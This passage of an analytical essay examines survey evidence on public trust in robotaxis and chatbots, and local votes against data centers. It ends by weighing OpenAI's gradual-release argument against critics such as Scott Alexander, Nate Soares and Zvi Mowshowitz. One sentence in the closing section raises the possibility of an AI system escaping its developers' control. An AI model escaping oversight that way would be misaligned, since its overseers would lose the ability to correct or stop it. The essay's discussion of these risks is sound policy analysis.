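Angelenos have also had much less contact with the cars. Waymo had about 300 in Los Angeles in June 2025, while 829 operated in San Francisco's outage area alone during the blackout that December. Los Angeles County has roughly twelve times as many people as San Francisco, so even if the Los Angeles fleet had tripled by the spring of 2026, the county would have had about a tenth as many cars per resident as San Francisco. The survey shows that having robotaxis somewhere in a county doesn't make most residents trust them, but it doesn't measure how residents would feel if they saw the cars on every block.

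### Riders and everyone else

Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* analyzed a national survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026. About 81% knew that companies offered rides in self-driving cars, but only 7% had taken one. Of those who had, nearly 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one.

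Riders were also about three times as likely as non-riders to feel at ease walking, cycling or driving near a self-driving car. They were three times as likely to trust AI-powered transportation to be more reliable and to support public investment in it.

Three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and the same share wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car manually if something went wrong. Support for both was about the same among riders and non-riders. Robotaxi passengers can't take over the car, so many riders like the service but want manual control that it doesn't offer.

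This is limited evidence against the worry that people who get used to the cars stop caring who oversees them. It is limited because almost anyone can agree that communities should have a say, including enthusiastic riders who might want to bring in more robotaxis and skeptics who might want to keep them out.

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar gap in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among riders, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders. The 40% is lower than Batur and Pendyala's 72% partly because it leaves out people who were only "somewhat" comfortable. The two surveys had close results for the whole population. Pew found 23% at least somewhat comfortable, and Batur and Pendyala found 24.7% comfortable riding alone.

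### How many people have really ridden?

Surveys disagree about how many Americans have ridden in a robotaxi, and some totals are too high to be about robotaxis alone. A Gallup poll put the share at 10% in October 2025 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*), which would be roughly 27 million adults. Waymo gave fewer than 20 million rides in 2024 and 2025 together, and many of its passengers rode repeatedly. Other robotaxi companies were much smaller.

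Some respondents must therefore have counted something else, such as a test car with a safety driver, a slow shuttle or a private car with driver assistance. Such confusion is common. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that only 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation. The 7% in Batur and Pendyala's survey probably includes some of the same mistakes, so the "riders" have had quite different experiences from one another.

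Another problem is that Pew Research Center asked "Do you *ever* ride in a driverless car" (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). A person who tried one ride, hated it and never went back could reasonably answer no. Those who answered yes would then look more comfortable with the cars than all those who had tried them, taken together, even if riding had changed nobody's mind.

### Separating the effect of riding from earlier differences

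Batur and Pendyala write that nothing matters more for comfort than firsthand experience. As a description of who feels comfortable, this is right, since experience predicted comfort better than age, education or income did. It doesn't follow that the experience caused the comfort. The gap between riders and non-riders has two parts:

Observed gap = effect of riding on riders + difference that existed before

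The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders has two parts. The effect of riding is the share of riders who are comfortable now minus the share who would have been comfortable if they had never ridden. The selection effect, the difference that existed before the riders rode, is that same hypothetical share minus the share of non-riders who are comfortable. The hypothetical share cancels when the two parts are added, so the survey can measure the total gap but not how much of it comes from each part.

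Suppose that half of the riders would have been comfortable without ever riding. The gap between riders and non-riders is 51 points (72 − 21). Riding would account for 22 of them (72 − 50), and the other 29 would have existed before anyone rode (50 − 21). Because only 7% of adults have ridden, those 22 points would raise the share of all adults who are comfortable by only about 1.5 points (0.07 × 22).

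The result depends heavily on the assumption.

| Riders who would have been comfortable anyway | Effect of riding on riders | Difference that existed before | Effect on the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | +51 points | 0 points | +3.6 points |
| 50% | +22 points | 29 points | +1.5 points |
| 72% | 0 points | 51 points | 0 points |
| 80% | −8 points | 59 points | −0.6 points |

In the top row, riders started out no different from anyone else. In the bottom row, riding made some people less comfortable, but riders would still report far more comfort than non-riders in a survey. Batur and Pendyala's figures are consistent with every row.

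Other evidence makes the top row unlikely. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65 (12.8% against 1.1%). Men were more than twice as likely as women, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college or an associate degree. Younger people, men and the highly educated were also the most comfortable with self-driving cars, so riders would have been more comfortable than average even without ever riding. Robotaxi users in Los Angeles were also mostly young and well educated, much like Uber and Lyft users.

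To ride in a robotaxi, a person has to download an app, request the car and get in, and anyone who feels afraid can stop at any step. This also suggests that most riders may have been comfortable beforehand, though friends, curiosity or a low fare could have persuaded others.

Riders were also more than four times as likely as non-riders to feel comfortable sharing a self-driving car with strangers, a gap of about 40 points or more. But Waymo's ordinary service doesn't put strangers together, so most of its passengers can't have learned from a ride what that would be like. Riding may have made them more relaxed about self-driving cars in general, but a simpler explanation for much of the gap is that adventurous people are more comfortable with all of these situations and were also the first to try the cars.

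By the same calculation, riding would have added less than four points to national comfort so far, even if it caused the entire 51-point gap. The effect could be larger in San Francisco, where a much larger share of residents could have ridden. If 30% of a city's adults had taken a ride and riding raised their comfort by 22 points, comfort across the city would rise by 6.6 points. That assumes later riders respond as the early ones did. They might change their minds more, because more of them start out afraid, or less, because their fear is harder to change.

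### What a ride experiment would need

Some researchers have surveyed people right after a ride, which captures their fresh impressions but doesn't measure any change in opinion. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, did this at a public science festival in Berlin in June 2018. Two small electric shuttles drove around hospital campuses at up to 12 kilometers an hour, each with an operator who could take over by remote control. Of the 535 people who rode, 125 filled in a questionnaire afterward.

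The passengers were fairly positive after the ride. They averaged 1.22 for acceptance on a scale from −2 to 2, and 3.29 for both trust and perceived safety on a scale from 1 to 5. But the researchers had not asked the same questions before the ride, so the passengers might have been at least as positive when they boarded. They had also chosen to attend a science festival and ride in an experimental vehicle. Zoellick and colleagues were mainly testing whether their questionnaire worked, and the study is more useful for that than as evidence that riding changes people's attitudes.

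The Valley Metro trial near Phoenix did survey its volunteers before and after their rides. But comparing their answers can't separate the effect of the rides from that of other events in those months, such as a crash in the news.

A randomized experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers would recruit people who had never ridden, offer a free ride to half of them chosen by lot, and later ask everyone how comfortable they felt. The two halves would be alike on average before the offer, so any difference afterward would come from the offer or from chance. Some people would refuse the ride, and some in the other half would ride anyway, so the researchers would have to adjust for that:

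Effect of riding = (comfort in invited group − comfort in other group) ÷ (share of invited group who rode − share of other group who rode)

If 36% of the invited group and 25% of the other group felt comfortable, the difference would be 11 points. If 60% of the invited group and 5% of the other group had ridden, the effect of riding would be 11 ÷ 0.55, or 20 points. This estimate would apply to people who rode only because they were offered a free trip. They are more useful to study than today's riders, because companies argue that exposure will win over people who would not have sought it out.

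The experiment wouldn't have to be large. With about 300 people in each half, researchers would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting an 11-point difference. But it would still measure only riders' reactions, not bystanders'.

### National opinion before 2025

National surveys can show whether opinion changed as robotaxis spread only if pollsters repeat the same question. Pew's 2026 survey found that 71% of adults would be not too or not at all comfortable in a driverless car, while 23% would be comfortable. In a 2017 survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, mentioned in Gallup (2018), 59% were uncomfortable and 23% were comfortable. The 2017 question was about riding "on a daily basis", so the 12-point difference in discomfort may come from the wording, and the matching 23% figures don't show that comfort stayed the same.

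AAA has asked American drivers for years whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Teslarati (2024) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) report its figures.

| Year | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023 and then eased, but in 2025 it was still above its 2022 level. The 2025 margin of error was 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book. If other years were similar, the margin on a change between two years would be about six points. The 13-point rise is well outside that margin, but the five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 could be sampling error.

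High-profile crashes may explain the jump, but probably not the best-known robotaxi crash of that year, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. AAA interviewed drivers in January for its 2025 survey, and if it did the same in 2023, the jump came nine months before that crash. An earlier rise is easier to link to a specific event. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported in May, two months after Elaine Herzberg's death, that 73% of drivers would be too afraid to ride, up from 63%.

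Gallup's comparison covers a longer period. It asked Americans the same questions in April 2018 and October 2025, as James reports.

| Answer | April 2018 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Would own or lease a driverless car | 19% | 19% |
| Would rather own a car they drive themselves | 75% | 73% |
| Expect driverless cars to be common within five years | 19% | 31% |
| Roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars | 28% | 19% |
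| Roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars | 47% | 58% |

Americans became more likely to expect driverless cars but less likely to think them safe. The 2018 poll reached only 718 adults and had a five-point margin of error, according to Gallup's 2018 report, but the 11-point rise in preference for human drivers is too large to dismiss as sampling error. The steady 19% is less informative about robotaxis, because a person who would happily hail one may still want to own an ordinary car or no car.

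James suggests that wider adoption may depend on more public exposure and trust, and notes that people who have ridden in the cars are more likely to see them as safer. The same selection effect weakens this argument. National confidence fell over the seven years Gallup covers while exposure increased, though most Americans' exposure was through the news.

### The same drivers, asked years apart

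The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) includes repeat responses from some of the same people, which is rare. The foundation, a research charity linked to AAA, surveys about 2,000 drivers a year and shows them a video explaining the levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car controls steering and speed while the driver stays responsible. At level 5, the car can drive itself anywhere at any time.

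Between 2019 and 2025, the share of drivers who would feel at least somewhat comfortable in a level 5 taxi or ride-hailing car fell, as did trust that level 4 and level 5 cars would reduce crashes. Today's robotaxis are level 4 because they drive themselves only within approved areas. Trust in level 2 and comfort with self-driving trains both rose.

The foundation asked 316 drivers which level they would choose for their own car, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who first chose level 5 later chose a lower level, and nearly half of those who first chose level 0 later chose a higher one. On its own, this pattern proves little, because people at either end of a scale can only move toward the middle, and careless answers alone would produce such a shift.

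The total movement across all 316 drivers is more informative, with about 35% moving to a lower level and 23% to a higher one. Careless answers should have produced roughly equal movement in both directions, so the group probably did become warier of full automation. These drivers don't necessarily represent the country, and their choice was about a car to own, not a robotaxi.

The rise in trust for level 2 is what we would expect if direct contact built confidence. Most newer cars can already keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead, so millions of drivers have used this technology. People came to trust it more while growing more doubtful about the kind of automation they mostly read about. But level 2 leaves a human in charge, and drivers may prefer it for that reason, however familiar they are with it. The foundation also points out that many drivers turn these systems off.

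### A recovery since the fall of 2025?

The most recent like-for-like comparison is more favorable to robotaxis. The polling firm YouGov asked many of the same questions in its two *Driverless Cars* surveys, which covered 1,164 adult citizens in September 2025 and 1,112 in May 2026.

| Answer | September 2025 | May 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars | 25% | 32% | +7 |
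| Very or somewhat worried about them | 75% | 69% | −6 |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| Oppose them there | 58% | 51% | −7 |
| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% | −8 |
| Expect widespread use to decrease them | 16% | 21% | +5 |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one driven by an average person | 7% | 7% | 0 |

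Most of these changes are slightly larger than sampling error would normally produce. Net support for driverless taxis in people's own towns rose by 14 points, from −34 to −20. The margin of error on that rise is about nine points, so the true rise could have been anywhere from 5 to 23 points. A third survey would show whether the rise was the start of a trend.

Riding can't explain much of the rise in support, because the share of people who said they had ridden in a driverless car went only from 3% to 4%. The share who believed driverless taxis were available where they lived rose more, from 12% to 19%. If the arrival of service had raised support by 30 points among that additional 7%, it would have added about two points nationally (0.07 × 30), leaving most of the rise unexplained.

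The regional figures also show no link between the improvement and the cars' presence. Enthusiasm rose by 9 points in the West, where Waymo has most of its business, but by 12 points in the Midwest, where it serves no city. It rose by 7 points in the South and 1 point in the Northeast. These differences could be chance, because each regional sample had only about 200 to 440 people and the margin of error on the change in the West or the Midwest is around ten points. The figures therefore can't rule out a local effect.

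If national support for robotaxis can rise by several points in eight months without much direct contact with them, some of the change in San Francisco may come from the same national causes. The polls can't show how much, because GrowSF's second poll came two months before YouGov's first.

The last row of the table gives the least reason to expect opinion to follow the evidence. In May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7% thought the opposite. Waymo's record on city streets supports the minority view. But YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, so respondents could reasonably have been thinking of another company, or of freeways, where Waymo has much less of a record.

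More knowledge of the technology hasn't reliably increased confidence. JD Power, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026. The share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58%. Over the same period, JD Power's confidence index, which combines seven measures of comfort and willingness to buy, stayed at 39 out of 100. It had been 37 in 2023. Knowing what full automation means is different from knowing how often the cars crash, so the study doesn't show that people would ignore good safety data.

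The study shows that people's trust depends on the task. About 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% would trust one to transport children. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who worked on the study, argued that companies need transparent performance data and clear accountability more than larger pilots or public education. His advice fits YouGov's finding in May that 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less.

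These surveys are consistent with confidence falling until about 2023 and then partly recovering. But they come from different pollsters who asked different questions, and the flat JD Power index is a reason for caution. The surveys do show that no change like San Francisco's had happened nationally by the spring of 2026.

### More willing to use Waymo, less impressed by it

In the fall of 2026, YouGov's daily brand tracking found that Americans' general impression of Waymo had declined during the year, while their willingness to consider using it had risen faster (*Tracking Waymo's appeal*, 2026).

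The two results are compatible, since a person may think less of Waymo after reading about its cars in construction zones and still want a ride home at midnight. The results may also reflect different groups of people. Waymo opened in many new cities in 2026, giving more people a reason to consider it, while people elsewhere saw only the bad news.

YouGov's May survey suggests why people might use a service they don't admire. Asked about the advantages of a driverless taxi over one with a driver, 45% chose not having to tip and 40% chose availability at all hours. Less risk of harm from a human driver was mentioned by 29%, which matches what women in Los Angeles said about harassment. Only 17% expected fewer accidents. As disadvantages, 59% named job losses for drivers and 59% named technical malfunctions.

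### Toronto and London

Polls in cities where robotaxis have only just arrived can show what people think before they have much direct contact with them. Waymo began testing in Toronto in October 2026 with a human behind the wheel. The following month, the polling firm Liaison Strategies surveyed 1,000 residents by automated phone call. Wilson reports that 64% supported these tests, but 36% supported paid rides with no driver and 51% opposed them. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by 30% to 13%.

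Nearly two-thirds of Torontonians preferred a gradual next step. About 35% wanted testing to continue with a driver and no public driverless rides, and 30% wanted to trial driverless rides in selected areas. Only 11% wanted an ongoing paid service, while 18% wanted to end the tests. San Francisco's officials asked for a similar gradual approach in 2023 and didn't get it.

If a Waymo and a car with a driver both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 15% of respondents said they would choose the Waymo and 71% the driver. If the Waymo cost $5 less, 27% would choose it, and nearly 60% would still pay more for a human driver. Respondents were guessing about a service that nobody in the city can use yet, so their actual behavior may differ.

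Waymo still had no permit for commercial service in London in mid-September 2026. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people there felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

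Londoners' objections to self-driving cars seem open to change, and people who expect the cars to become safe could change their minds once that happens. But they may not notice the improvement, since most Americans in YouGov's survey still preferred an average human driver after years of favorable crash data from Waymo.

Waymo doesn't plan to carry passengers in Toronto until 2028, so researchers can collect the before-and-after evidence there that is missing for Phoenix and San Francisco. The November 2026 poll is a slightly late baseline, because the test cars had already been on Toronto's streets for several weeks.

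## Chatbots: wider use and rising concern

San Franciscans came to support robotaxis as the cars spread through their city. But OpenAI's argument for gradual release is mainly about general systems such as ChatGPT, and Americans have grown more concerned about AI as they have used it more. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in 2026. In June 2026, 52% of adults said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021.

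### When concern rose

The timing doesn't fit the explanation that people tried chatbots and disliked what they found. The table combines yearly answers from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) with figures on ChatGPT use from the center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The two sets come from different surveys.

| Survey on concern | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Adults who used ChatGPT, same year |
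|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | No figure |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. More than three-quarters of those users (14 ÷ 18) would have had to become more concerned than excited for their experience alone to explain a 14-point rise. News and conversation about AI probably explain most of the increase.

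Since then, ChatGPT use has more than doubled while concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. The growth in use is probably real, even though Pew changed its questions in 2026 from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they ever use one. If anything, the new wording should have lowered the figure, because someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up could truthfully say yes only to the old question.

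Although the total held steady, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Adults under 30 are also the most likely to use ChatGPT. Younger people were among the most comfortable with self-driving cars, but they have grown steadily warier of AI in general, despite using it more than older people do.

Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Many people this age are starting careers, so they have more to lose than someone close to retirement. Like the taxi drivers in Wuhan, they may fear for their income.

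Other pollsters disagree about the recent trend. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share who expected more good fell by four points and the share with no answer fell by seven, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds. Pew's question lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, so its results may be less sensitive to that kind of change.

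None of these questions is about chatbots alone. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. GrowSF, by contrast, asked San Franciscans whether the city should allow a specific service. A person might want to keep ChatGPT legal, use it every day and still tell Pew that AI worries them.

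### Users and non-users

People who use AI often are more optimistic about it but share many specific worries with everyone else. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 1,320 adults. It defines light users as people who had used AI between once and "a few times" in the past month, and heavy users as those who had used it many times or almost every day.

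| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's effect on the country will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Its effect on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Its effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
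| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The first two rows resemble the gap between robotaxi riders and non-riders, and the same selection effect could explain them. People who expected good things from AI were more likely to start using it, and people who came to dislike it may have stopped.

Annenberg had interviewed nearly all the same people in February and March, and the changes between the two surveys make the second possibility worth taking seriously. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%. The gap in negative views between non-users and heavy users widened from 12 points to 25, although the share of all adults with a negative view barely changed. If some disappointed heavy users became non-users, the gap would widen without anyone's opinion changing. The groups are small enough that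 the widening could also be due to chance.

There is almost no gap on jobs and privacy, as we would expect if using a chatbot teaches people little about those risks. Regular users learn whether a chatbot can write a decent letter but not how many jobs will disappear, just as robotaxi riders learn little about crash rates.

Pew's February survey likewise found that people could benefit from chatbots and still distrust AI. About 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users found them helpful in this way. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good.

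In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. By 2026 that gap had closed, though men were still more likely to use them daily. Women were still more negative about AI, with 68% thinking it was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men.

### The votes against data centers

Some towns have to live beside data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* that local voters chose limits in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3, 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have favored them. McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that voters chose limits in 46 of 47 measures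 in the year up to November 13.

Many measures reach the ballot only because opponents organized, so those towns are not a random sample. But Annenberg's national polling also found that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area in the summer of 2026, up from 49% four months earlier. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. None of the robotaxi polls offers such direct evidence that the same people changed their minds.

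Opposition rose by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users. Only 17% of heavy users supported a local data center, but Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) found two-thirds support among the heaviest users, defined as the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day. This narrower definition can't explain the difference, because those supporters make up 12% of all adults (two-thirds of 18%), while supporters among heavy users in Annenberg's survey make up only about 6% (17% of 34%). Annenberg's figure was about 10% in the spring. The two surveys must differ in their samples or questions. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, which tends to reduce support.

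The votes are weaker evidence about exposure than they appear, because many were about buildings that did not exist yet. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected rezoning that would have let companies build data centers in four areas. Like Boston's drivers, they were judging a plan and had not lived with the result.

In two places where construction had already started, voters sided with the developers. Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, was the exception on November 3, when it voted 325 to 105 against a proposal for independent reviews and public hearings on large projects. On December 1, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, according to Platt (2026) in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*.

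These towns may have got used to their data centers, but other explanations for the votes are at least as plausible. Harwood's proposal would not have affected the existing project, and its mayor disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Clarksville voted on financing, not on whether the center would be built. Some people there may have wanted the town to get what it could from a building they expected would be finished anyway.

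Harwood's residents also had little chance to refuse the first project. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the new rules, said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer two months earlier. The developer said it holds many public meetings about its projects, beyond those the law requires.

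People can vote against a data center without opposing chatbots. Those who live near one may get noise, traffic and higher electricity bills, but they get the same chatbot as someone a thousand miles away. San Franciscans who put up with robotaxis on their streets could at least ride in them. This difference in who benefits may explain why even enthusiastic AI users don't want a data center nearby.

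### Can rising concern be adaptation?

People may grow more worried about a technology as they learn about it. If the risks are real, a public that became calmer as AI grew more capable would be adapting badly. The AI industry has given people some reason to worry. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of companies at the forefront of AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

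*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties agreed that it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Pew had found in February that almost the same share, 63%, said "too quickly", so this opinion seems stable too.

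Americans also distinguish between uses of AI, which suggests that their concern is more than a general dislike. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. For children's safety online, 11% expected a positive effect and 61% a negative one. Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about medicine (72% against 31%), but hardly more hopeful about privacy.

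The fact that people make distinctions doesn't prove that they judge the risks correctly. With robotaxis, researchers can compare public fears with the number of crashes per mile. No comparable figure exists for AI in general, and some of the questions are about the distant future. For example, 71% of adults predict fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and nobody can check that prediction until the 2040s.

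The jump in 2023 is hard to interpret for the same reason. It came too early for most people to have learned from using chatbots, but they could have learned from informed reporting or picked up a general sense of alarm. Pew's figures can't separate the two.

Worry helps a society adapt only if someone acts on it, and many Americans doubt their government will. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little.

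### Why chatbots are harder to adapt to than robotaxis

Robotaxis let people learn under fairly favorable conditions. General AI systems differ on several points that affect how quickly people and institutions can adjust.

| | Robotaxis | General AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What they do | Drive passengers within an approved area | Many tasks, with more added in each new version |
| How failures appear | Often in public, as a stalled or crashed car | Often in private, as bad advice or leaked data |
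| Who decides on release | Usually a state or national regulator | Usually the company, for users in many countries |
| How far harm can spread | A street, or a city during a blackout | Potentially everywhere people use the system |

Chatbots' changing abilities may matter most. Pittsburgh's cyclists could learn how a test car behaved near a railroad crossing because it did the same job every day. Waymo's move onto freeways only put a familiar task in a new setting, but it still led to a state order to stop. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and that the company expected it to do tasks lasting days or weeks soon. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has not seen what current ones can do.

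Rules have the same problem. California's emergency rules took effect about 41 months after a Cruise car drove into a fire scene. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every year, it would grow about 11-fold in 41 months (2^(41/12)). A regulator that took that long would be writing rules for systems that companies had long since replaced.

People can also encounter AI so indirectly that they don't notice it. When Pew asked people whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results, 10% weren't sure. Driverless cars are easy to notice, and San Francisco could count the ones that stalled, but a city has no way to see how often chatbots give its residents dangerous medical advice.

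Robotaxis also differ from chatbots in needing a permit, which is why the DMV could order Cruise off the road three weeks after a crash. A town that can now ban a data center still can't vote on the next version of ChatGPT. One advantage of chatbots is that a company running one on its own servers can change or withdraw it quickly, though it loses that control once it publishes a model for anyone to download.

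Chatbots are easier to adapt to in one way, because most of their individual mistakes are only words on a screen that the reader can check before acting. That protection weakens as companies let AI systems act without approval.

### OpenAI's two views of the future

In 2025, OpenAI remained optimistic about adaptation, writing that society "finds ways to co-evolve with the technology." It expected day-to-day life to feel surprisingly constant even as AI advanced quickly. As an example, it pointed out that daily life had gone on after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person.

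The same document describes two schools of thought about AI. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so people have time to adapt and ordinary policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. OpenAI concluded that if society can't adapt to this in the normal way, typical regulation probably can't do much either. Governments of several countries would then have to coordinate closely, and the whole field might need to consider slowing down as systems approached the ability to improve themselves.

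The claim that gradual exposure lets society adapt has an important limit. OpenAI is confident about systems near the level of 2025 but much less confident about the systems it is trying to build. A good record with chatbots or robotaxis supports only the confidence about systems near the 2025 level, unless later systems arrive at a similar pace.

OpenAI also wanted minimal new regulation for systems of that level and objected to a "50-state patchwork" of rules. Much of the institutional adaptation to robotaxis came from such a patchwork, since states wrote the binding rules while federal agencies sent letters. OpenAI can reasonably reply that 50 sets of rules would be more of a burden for a chatbot, which is the same product everywhere, than for a robotaxi, which stays in one city. But that is an argument for strong national rules rather than for few rules.

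The best-known defense of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that after a capable system is invented, companies still have to build useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work, which has usually taken decades. Electricity transformed factories only after owners redesigned them around it. In this view, slow adoption gives society time to adjust even if the technology improves fast.

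Robotaxis fit that account well, since 17 years passed between the start of Google's project and service in 15 cities. Chatbots fit it less well. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% in seven months of 2025. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about that kind of reorganization. Pew also found that about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

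Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. It gives an office worker time to retrain, but it doesn't help if one person uses a powerful system to make a weapon, or if a single system escapes its developers' control.

### Critics of the deployment argument

The simplest objection is that OpenAI doesn't follow its own reasoning. Scott Alexander argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one system, then wait until people had adapted and safety researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought nobody could believe society had adapted to any of them.

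He also set out the best arguments for moving fast. Careful companies that are ahead may do better to save their lead and slow down just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers will have more relevant systems to study. Making the easy software improvements now might also make later progress depend on huge computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. And an early scare could alert the world years before a catastrophe instead of months. Alexander doubted that all this would work, because rivals had quickly caught up with OpenAI and the plan relied on companies and governments behaving well at the last moment.

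The robotaxi record gives some support to the argument about early scares. The Cruise crash and the blackout led to changes while the damage was still limited. But the quickest binding response came from a regulator that already had the power to stop the cars. A scare about AI would be less useful if no regulator had similar power.

Alexander's standard is too strict if taken literally, because society never finishes adapting to anything. San Francisco's 2023 proposal to expand robotaxi service in fixed steps was more practical. The state rejected it, so the city's experience can't show whether waiting between steps would have worked better.

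Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, makes a deeper objection. He expects sharp changes in what AI can do, and doesn't think releasing weaker systems first will make them more gradual. Humanity might still get only one chance to handle the first system powerful enough to be dangerous. He adds that developers can learn about their systems in other ways, such as studying how they work internally.

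OpenAI replies that progress is continuous, so each system prepares people for the next. If that is true, Soares's objection is much weaker. But smooth progress can still have sudden effects, as the growth of Waymo's fleet did during the blackout. Lessons from weaker AI systems might likewise stop applying once a system passes some threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he agrees that releasing models step by step helps for now, but only if companies take proper precautions and use the process partly to work out when to stop. He disputes that progress has been smooth, and lists several models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, that plausibly brought abrupt changes. A later change could make existing safety measures useless just as failures became more dangerous.

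A defender of the policy could answer that people absorbed all the earlier jumps without disaster. Mowshowitz replies that when a technology improves exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will respond too late. His condition is a fair test of the policy, because a company that learns from each release should be able to name results that would make it hold back the next one. When OpenAI promised to change its plans if necessary, it named no such results.

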